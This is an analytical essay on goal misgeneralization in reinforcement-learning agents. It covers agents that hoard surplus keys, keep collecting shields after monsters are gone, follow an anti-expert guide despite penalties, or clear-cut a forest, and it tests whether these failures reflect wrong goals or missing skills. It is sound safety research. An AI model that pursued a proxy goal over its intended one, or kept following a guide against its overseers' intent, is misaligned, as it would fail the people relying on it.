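In training, every key could open a chest, so the agent lost nothing by taking them all. In the test, fetching a surplus key only wastes time. With the same discount of 0.999 per step as in the other experiments, a detour of 20 steps reduces a reward of 1 to 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. If several chests are still unopened, the detour delays opening all of them and reduces the reward from each by about 2 per cent.

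In a hypothetical test maze with three chests and six keys, moving from one object to the next always takes ten steps. Opening a chest gives a reward of 1, which is discounted to 0.999ˢ if the chest is opened at step s.

| What the agent does | Steps at which chests open | Discounted return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between key and chest | 20, 40, 60 | 2.883 | none |
| Takes three keys, then opens three chests | 40, 50, 60 | 2.854 | 1.0% |
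| Opens two chests, takes all the other keys, opens the last chest | 20, 40, 90 | 2.855 | 1.0% |
| Takes all six keys, then opens three chests | 70, 80, 90 | 2.769 | 3.9% |
| Opens two chests and never opens the third | 20, 40 | 1.941 | 32.7% |

Even an agent that takes every key before opening a chest loses less than 4 per cent of the reward. A delay would have to last almost 700 steps to halve the value of a chest. Collecting surplus keys is therefore a small mistake, measured by reward, as long as the agent eventually opens the chests.

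This also means that training would have done little to discourage the habit even if it had included some surplus keys. If a tenth of the training mazes had been like the one in the example, an agent that always took all the keys first would have lost about 0.4 per cent of its average return.

It also makes the low test return harder to explain. If the maximum was the same in both kinds of maze, detours alone could hardly have made the return much lower, so the agent must have left chests unopened. Chasing the drawn keys would contribute to this, but Langosco and colleagues call those episodes occasional. The agent may also have run out of time or been bad at finding chests. If Barnett was right that chests would turn up on the way to the next key, training gave the agent little practice at looking for them, and part of the shortfall would come from a missing skill rather than a preference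 for keys.

### Keys as ends in themselves

At least four explanations fit the agent's behaviour. It may value keys for their own sake. It may follow a fixed order, collecting all the keys and then opening the chests. It may aim to open chests without having learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. Or it may be unable to tell a key in the inventory display from one in the maze.

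The main evidence that the agent values keys is that it makes detours for keys it can't use. But keys can't be all it values, because it also opens chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that valued only the number of keys it carried would avoid chests, and one that valued only picking up keys would have no reason to visit them. This is why the description by Langosco and colleagues also includes visits to chests.

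The agent might value keys very little. Suppose a level ends when the agent opens the last chest, as it does in a later version of the game. An agent that valued keys at all would then want to collect the spare ones first, because it could not come back for them. A 20-step detour would be justified if a key was worth just over 2 per cent as much as a chest, so an agent that cares about chests nearly fifty times as much as keys could still clear the maze of keys before opening the last chest.

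In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse what happens when a reward function rewards a means to the real goal. They distinguish a state's reward, r, from its value, V, which reflects the reward expected to follow from it. A mistaken reward function that mixes the two is equivalent to (1 − β)r + βV, where β is above 0 and at most 1. In the training mazes, picking up a key earned no reward but had a high value, because each key would open a chest.

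In their example, the true reward is −1 for each step the agent spends at the means and a large value, M, for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a long time in a state with zero reward before it can try again. If M is large enough and the wait is long enough, even a small β makes staying at the means forever optimal under the mistaken reward. The agent then earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest possible average.

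The keys-and-chests agent trained on a correct reward, so its mistake has a different origin. But if it values keys for themselves, it behaves as though its reward contained some β. According to Marklund and colleagues, such a mixture is dangerous when the agent can reach the goal only rarely and can return to the means as often as it likes. Keys in a maze don't meet the second condition, because the agent can pick each one up only once. When they are gone, even an agent that prefers keys has nothing better to do than open chests. But the keys in the display stay on the screen no matter how long the agent spends trying to reach them.

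A similar thing happened in the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that trained on a learned reward function and stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the function rewarded it for being there. The keys-and-chests agent, however, gets nothing from the corner of the screen, so valuing keys can't fully explain what it does there.

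### A bad order or a failure to count

adamShimi suggested a different description under the post by jbkjr and Langosco: "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". He asked whether the agent does go on to open all the chests when it doesn't get stuck on the inventory.

In training, this order would have been nearly as good as any other. In a maze with three keys, six chests and the same distances as in the example, taking all the keys first is 1 per cent worse than alternating. If the keys are close together, it could even be better. An agent that learned this order would have the right goal, in the sense that everything it does leads to opening chests, and its only fault in the test would be wasting time.

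The published account only partly fits this description. In it, the agent collects all the keys before opening the "remaining" chests, which implies that it has already opened some. It may open nearby chests and otherwise prioritize keys. If the same number of chests was available in both kinds of maze, a low return would also be evidence against the fixed order, because an agent that eventually opened every chest should lose only a few per cent. Counting the chests left unopened in episodes without the inventory problem would answer adamShimi's question directly.

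On the counting explanation, the agent collects keys because keys have always let it open chests, and it hasn't learned when to stop. In training there were always more chests than keys, so learning to compare the two wouldn't have helped. The comparison first matters in the test, where there are more keys than chests. The same explanation could apply to agents in another game that gather shields they don't need.

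But an agent could avoid most surplus keys without comparing anything, by going to the nearest chest whenever it carries a key. One reader of Barnett's proposal expected an agent that could see the whole maze to learn this rule and therefore do well in the test. The agent's failure to count explains its behaviour only if it also failed to learn this simpler rule. Failing to learn it wouldn't be surprising, since the rule would have earned only slightly more reward in training than gathering several keys at once.

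The order in which the agent collects things is weak evidence for deciding between these explanations. An agent whose only goal was to open chests would do best to open one next to it before fetching another key. But with such a mild discount, it would lose very little reward by fetching the key first, and training might never have corrected this.

A maze with keys and no chests would be more informative. An agent that values keys should still collect them all. An agent that wants chests but can't compare numbers might stop collecting keys, since noticing that there are no chests is easier than counting chests. The test would be more conclusive if the agent stopped, because an agent that kept collecting keys might only be following a habit. Researchers could also vary the number of chests while keeping the number of keys the same. If the agent made fewer detours for keys when there were fewer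 chests, its interest in keys would depend at least partly on their use in opening chests.

Barnett had proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collected keys as well as possible and one that opened chests as well as possible. This would show how far the trained agent was from the best play at each task. But it would not distinguish the explanations, because an agent that valued keys, one that followed a fixed order and one that couldn't count would all resemble the key collector until the keys ran out.

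### The keys in the inventory display

The inventory episodes look much more like a failure of perception. Walking towards a picture of a key that the agent already has does not help it open chests. The most natural explanation is that the network responds to the keys drawn in the inventory as it would to keys in the maze.

The agent can't always chase the keys shown in the corner display. In training, it had to carry a key to every chest it opened, so the display showed at least one key each time. An agent that always chased that key would have earned very little reward, so this one must have learned to ignore the display in ordinary circumstances, perhaps because it usually showed only a few keys. In the test, surplus keys pile up, and the display may show more than it ever did in training. If so, collecting surplus keys helps cause the perceptual error by making the display look unfamiliar.

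Mistaking the inventory display for part of the maze can't explain the hoarding, because the agent also makes detours for real keys, which it detects correctly and reaches. The mistake explains only where the agent looks for another key, not why it pursues one when it already has enough and there is a chest to open. The inventory episodes therefore involve two problems, a perceptual error and whatever draws the agent to surplus keys.

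The agent's attempts to reach keys in the display also fit awkwardly with the idea that it keeps its skills in the test. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted getting stuck as a capability failure. An agent that spends the rest of an episode trying to reach part of the display is also stuck, yet they present this as part of the evidence that it has learned to pursue keys. Both descriptions seem right, because the agent has lost the ability to tell which keys it can reach, and its resulting behavior suggests that it is looking for keys.

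### A version with a separate inventory

This confusion is much less likely in the version of the game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. Their agent receives five grids of yes-or-no values instead of a colour picture. The grids separately show the walls, the mouse, the chests, the keys still in the maze and the keys the mouse is carrying, so a carried key never appears in the same grid as a key in the maze. The mazes are 13 by 13 squares, and the agent sees the whole maze at once. Ordinary training mazes contain 3 keys and 10 chests, and test mazes contain 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the keys allow, or after 128 steps.

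Agents trained entirely or almost entirely on the ordinary mazes still did badly in the test, so the failure doesn't require a confusing display or a partial view of the maze. This is good evidence that the inventory episodes are a separate problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether these agents were still competent by measuring how many keys they carried on average. Only three keys are useful in a test maze, so an agent carrying more than three probably prioritizes keys too much. The agents with low returns tended to carry more keys. The researchers conclude that the agents kept enough of their skills to pursue the proxy.

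But an agent that was bad at finding chests would also end up carrying many keys. It picks up every key it steps on, there are more than three times as many keys as chests, and it uses a key only when it opens a chest. The number of keys an agent carries therefore doesn't show whether it went out of its way for them. The length of its detours for keys would be a better measure, especially when it already has enough keys and a chest is nearby.

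Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that picking up several keys before going to a chest can be the best route if it makes the later chests quicker to open. To find the best possible return in a maze, they had a program compare 21,600 orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. Because there are only three chests to open, only keys beyond the third are certain to be useless.

A result from the opposite shift supports the idea that a missing skill is part of the problem. Agents trained only with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. They had probably never needed to search for a scarce key, just as the other agents had never needed to search for a scarce chest. It would be odd to say instead that they had come to value chests too much. The two failures may have different causes, but the symmetry is a reason not to attribute the first one entirely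 to a wrong goal.

The network can learn to handle the test mazes, since ordinary training was enough once about a tenth of the training mazes had many keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that train more often on the mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. When the program calculated that best return exactly, agents did well even if only one training maze in 100,000 had many keys. When it instead used the best return an agent had achieved in the maze so far, the most flexible of these methods did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests in the maze, agents rarely achieved a high return by luck, so their past results gave little indication of how much better they could do.

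The agents could have succeeded without learning to count, by going to a chest whenever they had a key. None of these studies examined whether the network represents the number of keys left over, so the explanations are based only on behaviour.

### Why chests are not like coins

Keys are a means to the reward because the agent needs them to open chests, whereas the end of the level in CoinRun only showed where the coin would be. Langosco and colleagues therefore classify keys as an instrumental goal, unlike the directional and location proxies in CoinRun. In the test, pursuing keys still helps the agent at first and becomes a mistake only once it has enough of them.

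The keys-and-chests agent finds, reaches and opens chests at least some of the time, so a general inability to recognize the rewarded object is not a plausible explanation for its behavior. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, might not have detected the coin at all. It is still unclear whether the keys-and-chests agent gives keys too much weight or can't work out how many it needs, and those two faults would have looked the same in training.

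## The agents that collect needless shields and follow a misleading guide

The keys-and-chests agent would have had to compare two numbers or change its route to avoid collecting surplus keys. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent keeps collecting shields even though it only has to notice that no monsters are left. They also describe an agent that follows a guide to the wrong places, although it receives a penalty each time.

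### Shields after the monsters are gone

The game, monster gridworld, starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield when caught, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to ten shields. Each turn, the monsters have a 20 per cent chance of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun them for long.

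Picking up a shield earns nothing, but it can be worth more than an apple while monsters are around. In one episode that Shah and colleagues illustrate, the agent loses 4 points in three steps before it picks up a shield and destroys a monster. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents on episodes of 25 steps, ten on 100 steps and ten on 200. They discarded the best and worst of each group, then tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. There are almost always monsters on the grid in the first 25 steps. After that, the agents have often destroyed them all, but those trained on 25 steps keep collecting shields at the expense of apples. Over the whole test, they collect more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behave almost identically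 to those trained on 200. Once the monsters are gone, both groups pick up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random, presumably by accident.

In the coin and maze experiments, the researchers changed the game for the test. Here they only let it run for longer, and the agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters. There is little doubt that it kept its skills, since it needed them to destroy the monsters.

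The agent's preference for shields is only partial. On their website, Shah and colleagues write that it "doesn't switch completely" to apples. They describe a spectrum of goals that fit the training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters, and place the agent somewhere in the middle. But their figures are averages over eight agents, so some agents may instead have switched to apples while others didn't. The maze agents that chose between coloured lines and gems had opposite preferences even when they differed only in their random seed.

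### Valuing shields or not knowing when to stop

On the wrong-goal reading, the agent values shields as well as apples. On the capability reading, it never learned to seek shields less when there are no monsters, because monsters had almost always been present.

Shah and colleagues point out that the training data contained the information needed to tell these goals apart. The agent received points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But the training algorithm doesn't identify which events earned the points. It would have reinforced moves towards shields because shields prevented penalties, much as PPO reinforced moves towards keys. The agent could have learned to fetch shields this way without learning that they are only useful against monsters.

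The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives another rule that fits the training, which is to collect exactly five shields, one for each monster, and then collect apples. An agent with this rule would do well in the long test without checking whether any monsters were left. The post suggests that training may favour simpler goals because a network needs fewer parameters to encode them, and "collect shields and apples" is simpler than any rule with a condition attached. This explanation is consistent with both a wrong goal and a failed skill, since the goal is simpler only because it leaves out the condition that the agent failed to learn.

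Noticing that there are no monsters should be much easier than counting keys. The agent sees the whole grid, with a separate layer for each kind of object, so the monster layer is empty when there are none. The agent also dodges monsters, so it must respond to them somehow. But an agent can seek shields and avoid monsters without the monsters having much effect on how strongly it seeks shields. In 25-step episodes, it would have gained little from making its pursuit of shields depend on whether there were monsters.

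To find out whether the agent treats shields as protection, researchers could vary the number of monsters while keeping everything else the same. They could also watch whether it keeps collecting shields once it has ten, since an eleventh would give it no more protection. An agent that stopped at ten would probably be collecting them for protection. One that continued might value shields for themselves, or it might not have learned about the limit because it never carried ten during its short training episodes.

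Shah and colleagues designed the game to produce this failure. In the comments under their forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah recalled that they knew from the start which mechanism they wanted and had to adjust the game quite a bit to get clean results. Early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Others seemed to move almost at random, perhaps because the objects were so densely packed that planning a route brought little benefit. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is. The wandering agents would not have met the retained-capability criterion, so the final agents' competence is partly a result of the team's adjustments.

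### Following a guide to the wrong spheres

Nobody designed the other failure, and Shah said that it took no coaxing at all. It occurred in an agent that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained to learn from others (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes between episodes. It isn't told the order. It earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that. It loses 1 point for entering a wrong sphere, which then counts as a new start. The reverse of the right order is also right, so with n spheres a randomly chosen order is correct with probability 2/(n−1)!, which is 1 in 12 for five spheres.

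During training, a bot that knows the order appears and disappears at random. The agent has a memory, so it can follow this expert and then repeat the route alone. Following the bot earns no reward in itself, although a separate part of the training teaches the network to predict where the bot is.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with five spheres and a partner that stayed for the whole episode. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it and kept losing points.

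| Partner | The agent's score |
|---|---|
| Expert | About the same as the expert's |
| None | At most about a fifth of the expert's |
| Anti-expert | Negative, and far worse than a random policy's |

The figure for no partner is an estimate based on Bhoopchand and colleagues' measure of the agent's reliance on the expert, ((F + H)/2 − S)/E, where E is the expert's score, F is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, H is its score with the expert present for the first half, and S is its score alone. The agent they chose to analyze averaged at least 0.8 on this measure in training. If the agent doesn't outscore the expert, F and H are at most E, so S is at most 0.2E. Shah and colleagues used different tasks from these training tasks, so the rows of the table are only roughly comparable.

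Under the scoring rules, an agent that follows the anti-expert through ten spheres earns 1 point for the first and loses 9 for the rest, for a total of −8. According to Shah and colleagues, doing nothing or acting randomly would usually earn 0 or 1. The agent's skills therefore lead it to a lower score than an agent without any would get, whereas the CoinRun agent could at worst earn nothing.

### Whether the agent could have done better

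Unlike most trained agents, this one has access to its reward, because its network receives the reward from the previous step along with its sensor readings. It could therefore remember a penalty and change course in the same episode. Shah and colleagues would have liked it to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, notice the penalty, and then explore to find the right order.

This wouldn't be hard for an agent with a good memory. Five spheres form ten pairs, and five of those pairs are neighbours in the right order. Each penalty reveals one of the other five, as long as the agent doesn't double back, so an agent that remembered its mistakes would make at most five. By comparison, Bhoopchand and colleagues' expert scored about 23.5 on average in a flat world with five spheres.

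But the trained agent apparently can't do this. Bhoopchand and colleagues show that it fails the task when the bot is absent for the whole episode. Agents trained without any expert did no better. They learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored 0.

The agent's design doesn't prevent it from learning to find the order alone. In an easier version, with four spheres on flat ground, a similar agent first learned to follow the expert bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), the journal version of the paper, reports that this agent eventually outscored the bot. The researchers kept their main agent from reaching this last stage by making the tasks harder as it improved, because they wanted to study how it learned from others. They therefore intended the agent to depend on a guide,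 though they didn't plan for it to follow a misleading one.

This supports the capability reading, because an agent that can't find the order can't do what the designers wanted when its guide is wrong from the start. But standing still would have scored higher than imitating the anti-expert, and it requires no knowledge of the order. The agent would only have had to treat repeated penalties as a reason to stop following.

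The agent had little reason to learn that during training. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. If it was penalized while following one, it had probably entered the wrong sphere by its own mistake, and the best response was to get back behind the expert. They suggest training with varied experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to follow.

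They also found one unit in the network's memory that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakens this activity when the agent is alone, but not when the expert is present. Information about reward therefore reaches the network's memory, but the expert's presence seems to override it. The researchers illustrate this unit with only a few episodes, and other parts of the network may treat penalties differently.

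### A guide that goes wrong halfway

Another of Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests is harder to explain as a failure of capability. The bot took a correct route for 900 steps, half the episode, then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed. In a companion episode, the bot vanished after 900 steps on a correct route, and the agent continued on that route alone. By the halfway point, then, the agent should have known a good route and been able to follow it without help, so its inability to find the order can't explain why it followed the bot onto the incorrect route.

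The researchers show only one episode of each kind, but it is well established that the agent remembers routes. In their other tests, it kept scoring well for several stretches of 900 steps after the expert left.

A defender of the capability reading can reply that the agent never had to choose between its memory and the bot in training. Following was right whenever the bot was in view, and the agent needed its memory only when the bot was gone, so it may have learned to recall a route only when there is no bot to follow. But this is a weaker claim than saying the agent couldn't do any better, because the agent has the skill it needs and doesn't use it. And a rule of using memory only when there is no bot to follow looks much like a goal of following.

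In a third episode, the bot took an incorrect route and then vanished, and the agent repeated the incorrect route alone. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's goal as "follow the red agent", meaning the bot. That description can't explain what the agent does when there is no bot. The longer paper's description, "imitate demonstration", fits better. It also fits a test in which the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions. In 1,000 trials, every full circuit the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction, though the other would have earned the same reward.

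Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agent memorizes a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert leaves. If the agent remembers only a path, it may not represent the order at all, and copying would be its only way to pursue the goal of visiting the spheres in the right order.

### The case for calling these wrong goals

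Langosco and colleagues allowed that their CoinRun agent might not recognize a coin in a new place. That doubt hardly applies to these two agents, because one collects apples and shields and dodges monsters, and the other enters the right spheres when it has a good guide. But the first may have failed to infer from what it perceives that shields are useless without monsters, and the second may have failed to infer that a guide who leads it into penalties is not worth following.

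Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the agent does well in training but badly in the new setting, remains visibly capable there, and is nearly optimal at some non-trivial task. The sphere agent appears to meet all three conditions, since it gets past obstacles and follows the anti-expert closely. Shah and colleagues also stress that it keeps following even though it can observe its negative reward. However, this only means that the reward is among the network's inputs, and a network may not use every input. The maze agents that relied on the green channel, for example, made no use of the red line in their input.

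The paper lists moving through the environment and imitating another agent as the sphere agent's capabilities. Neither is enough to find the right order when the guide is wrong from the start. Yet under the paper's own definition, the agent must still be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little further training would make it good at the task. The agent that learned to experiment with four spheres makes this plausible, but the paper reports no such training for the agent it tested. The episode in which the guide goes wrong halfway supports the paper's classification better than its own test does, because in that episode the agent had already shown that it could manage alone.

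It is less clear whether the shield agent meets the third condition. Shah and colleagues compare it with a random agent and with agents trained for longer, but not with the best possible collector of apples and shields. The case that it is capable of the intended goal is stronger, because once the monsters are gone, it only has to walk to apples, which it can already do and still does some of the time.

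## What the definitions of retained capability measure

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earn little reward while acting as though it has some goal. The two groups' formal definitions classify some of the cases differently.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in 2018. It compares two descriptions of a system: an "agent" pursues a goal, while a "device" responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. The better description is the one that makes the system's path, τ, more probable. Nobody knows in advance which goal or rule to try, so the method averages over many:

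p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the candidate rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the candidate rules d

η(R) is the weight of each candidate reward R before the path is known. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its paths. Its most likely behavioural objectives are then the rewards with the largest p(τ | R) η(R).

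Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using scripted paths instead of paths from a trained network. Each accessible square is the target of one candidate reward, which gives an agent 1 for reaching that square, and all candidates have equal weight. A candidate agent heads for its target but moves at random with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device's only input is the kind of cell ahead of it (empty, wall, start or goal). The table gives −ln p for each description, so a smaller number means a better fit.

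| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its training place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal's old place after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random walk from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the goal's old place is meant to imitate the maze agent that ignores the cheese. Its figure is 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times more probable under the agent description. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability of "agent" is 1/(1 + e^(14.1 − 30)), which is almost 1. The random walk imitates a policy that memorized one route and cannot navigate anywhere else. Here the device description's figure is lower by about 3, so the probability of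 "agent" is only a few per cent. The device description's figure of 69 matches pure chance, since 50 random choices among four moves give 50 × ln 4, or 69.3.

The test separates these paths well, but it cannot show why a policy went to the wrong square. Suppose a policy seeks the goal wherever it is, but its faulty detector keeps reporting the old location. It would follow the same path as the misgeneralizing policy, with the same values of 14.1 and 30. Every accessible square is a candidate target, so some candidate reward will fit wherever the detector sends the policy. If the detector reported a different place at every step, the policy would wander and probably be classified as a device. The test therefore distinguishes steady errors from erratic ones, regardless of whether the fault is in the detector or the goal. The experiment could not have revealed this problem because its candidate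 agents receive positions as coordinates and don't have to recognize anything.

The result also depends on the choice of candidates. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the CoinRun actor had learned to move right, but in the grid, a policy that always moves right would be classified as a device. For a straight run of 15 squares, averaging over ε contributes a factor of about 1/12 under either description. A quarter of the possible rules respond to an empty cell by moving right, so p_device is about 1/48. The agent description needs one particular target out of roughly 400, so p_agent is about 1/4,800, or somewhat more if several targets fit the same path.

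The CoinRun agent also jumps and dodges. A device that sees only one cell could hardly do this, but one that responds to the whole picture could, and the trained network is itself an extreme case of such a device. Whether CoinRun passes the test would depend on how much initial weight these more complex devices receive. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They inferred the objectives in CoinRun, the mazes and the keys-and-chests game from the agents' behaviour, without using the formula.

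### Where recognizing a coin belongs

Langosco and colleagues also explain the distinction informally, saying that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics (how it responds to actions), and goals to understanding the reward function. This may be why they call the failure one of goals even though they say their agent "might not recognize the coin". The reward function rewards touching the coin, so an agent that doesn't recognize the coin has misunderstood the reward.

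This is partly right, because an agent can't aim for an object that it can't pick out. But it treats recognizing coins as part of the goal by stipulation. Touching a saw ends the attempt, which is a fact about dynamics, so failing to detect saws counts as a capability failure, while failing to detect coins would count as a goal failure even if the network had exactly the same kind of fault. Touching the coin also ends the episode, so the coin is part of the dynamics as well as the goal.

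If applied consistently, the explanation would reclassify some of the group's own results. In the keys-and-chests game, the dynamics, not the reward function, make extra keys useless. If the agent hoards keys because it never learned when to stop, it has misunderstood the dynamics, and that is a capability failure. The same applies to the agent that collects shields when no monsters are left.

Perception has no clear place in this scheme. Dynamics and reward are functions of the game's state, but the agent receives a picture, so an agent that knew the dynamics and reward perfectly would still fail if it misread the picture. That is probably why Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down.

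### Capability as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues consider a model capable of a task in a given setting if "it can be quickly tuned to perform task X well" in that setting, relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a new prompt or further training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Under these definitions, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in the test setting has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope that others will improve on it.

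A definition based on tuning works best where tuning can hardly teach the model anything. One example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which was prompted with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. When then given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after being told. If adding an example without unknowns to the prompt stopped the needless question, Gopher must already have been able to add, because one such example would hardly have taught it how.

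With a game-playing network, further training may create the skill it is supposed to reveal. To apply the definition to CoinRun, researchers would train the original agent a little more on levels with randomly placed coins, train a new network on the same levels, and compare how long each takes to become good at collecting coins. The original agent would almost certainly win, because it can already run, jump and dodge, while the new network has to learn everything. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent, which improved after only 0.05 per cent of the original training, also suggests that tuning would be quick. So the CoinRun agent would probably count as capable of collecting moved coins even if it had no coin detector at all before tuning.

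Researchers could make the comparison more informative by training a third network to reach the end of levels that contain no coins, so that it learned to run and jump without ever seeing one, and then tuning it in the same way. If it learned to collect coins as fast as the original agent, knowledge of coins would not explain the original agent's speed. They could also freeze the original agent's convolutional layers and tune only the layers above. If the agent then learned to collect coins, the frozen layers must already have carried enough information to find them. Freezing everything up to the penultimate layer would probably be too strict, since the helper policy that Trinh and colleagues trained on that layer's activity found no usable sign of the coin.

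The CoinRun network that Hilton's group blinded to buzzsaws is a harder case for the definition. A little training might well repair the damage, and the network would then count as capable of avoiding saws even while blinded. On this definition, an easily fixed perceptual failure is not a failure of capability. That is a reasonable way to measure how close a network is to having a skill, but someone who asks whether the CoinRun agent can detect a moved coin usually wants to know whether it can do so without further training.

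The definition can also leave a failure unclassified. Shah and colleagues class the case of the agent with the upside-down view as a capability failure. If brief training on inverted pictures restored the agent's performance, it would have the capability by their definition. But its behaviour in the test fits no other goal, so the case would not be goal misgeneralization either.

In another of their games, the agent never stops learning, so its continued training works something like the tuning experiment. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing and extremely slowly when none are left. The intended behaviour is to chop sustainably. Early on, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted its experience equally well. Once it became competent, it usually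 cut down every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained. Later it mostly waited until there were at least seven before chopping.

Shah and colleagues present the tree-chopping agent as a case of goal misgeneralization and list its capability as chopping trees at a given speed. By their own measure, however, the slow recovery is some evidence that the agent was not yet capable of sustainable chopping when it destroyed the forest. The evidence is weak because an agent in a world without trees has little to learn from. A fair test would be to place a copy of the agent from that moment in worlds with plenty of trees and compare how quickly it and a new agent learn to chop sustainably.

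### Which capability the agent retains

All these definitions need someone to specify the capability in question, and the answer changes with the choice. The CoinRun agent retains its ability to dodge obstacles when the coin moves. It does not show an ability to find a moved coin. The other cases can be described in the same two ways:

| Case | Skill that clearly survives | Skill in doubt |
|---|---|---|
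| CoinRun | Reaching the end of the level alive | Finding a coin away from the wall |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the top right | Reaching cheese far from the corner |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | Judging when it has enough |
| Shields and monsters | Collecting shields and apples | Recognizing when shields are useless |
| Coloured spheres | Following a partner past obstacles | Finding the order without a good guide |

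Read alone, the middle column suggests that the agents kept their capabilities and had the wrong goals, while the right-hand column suggests that they lacked skills. The choice of column is not independent of the verdict. In training, running to the end of a level and finding the coin were the same behaviour, so anyone who calls that behaviour "reaching the end" and then observes that it survives has already described the agent by its supposed new goal.

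The best reply is that finding the coin was never a separate skill. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent "retaining the capabilities it had on the training distribution". In the training levels, the agent never had to find a coin anywhere but at the wall, so it had no ability to find one elsewhere that it could lose when the coin moved. It did learn to cross levels safely, and it still does. On this view, the right-hand column lists things that the designers wanted but the agents never learned, so they are not lost capabilities.

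This reply successfully defends the label, but it counts only the loss of existing skills as failure, so a blindness the agent has had since training never counts against it. The CoinRun agent would meet the retained-capability criterion whether or not it could see a moved coin, so meeting the criterion is no evidence against the perceptual reading. The reply also fails under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the agent to have the capabilities that the intended goal needs in the test, even if training never called for them.

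The CoinRun agent may also have had a coin-related skill to lose. The coin feature in the network that Hilton's group studied seemed to lose most of its effect when the coin moved. This looks more like a skill that broke down than one that never existed, but the evidence concerns the critic, not the actor.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned the criterion into two measurements for their maze games. On 256 levels where the proxy and the intended goal require the same behaviour, the agents scored well on the true reward. On 256 levels where the two require different behaviour, the researchers scored the agents by the proxy, which they had never used in training. Changes in this score mirrored changes in the true reward, and they concluded that the agents kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. This method is better than relying on deaths in the training levels, as the CoinRun sweep did, because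 it measures competence in the situations where the agents fail and rules out agents that have broken down. But both measurements concern skills from the middle column of the table, and an agent that could not detect the true goal could pass them.

### Optimal for some other goal

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They describe an environment as a set of causally linked variables, and a distribution shift as a change to how some of those variables behave. An agent is "robustly capable" if it acts optimally under every shift. An agent goal-misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the training objective U in all the training conditions, but in the new conditions acts optimally for some other objective Ũ and does very badly on U.

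None of the agents in these experiments is strictly optimal. The maze agents sometimes get stuck in corners, and even a well-trained CoinRun agent occasionally dies in ordinary levels. Because the definition is an idealization for proving theorems, this is a smaller problem than how freely Ũ can be chosen. Read literally, the definition allows an objective that values all outcomes equally, which makes any behaviour optimal. Elsewhere in the paper, Friedl and colleagues use a stricter condition, that any behaviour optimal by Ũ must do very badly by U under some shift. This rules out the objective that values all outcomes equally, but not the objective of standing still. An agent that froze in the new conditions would be optimal by that objective, although Friedl and colleagues clearly mean to exclude mere breakdowns.

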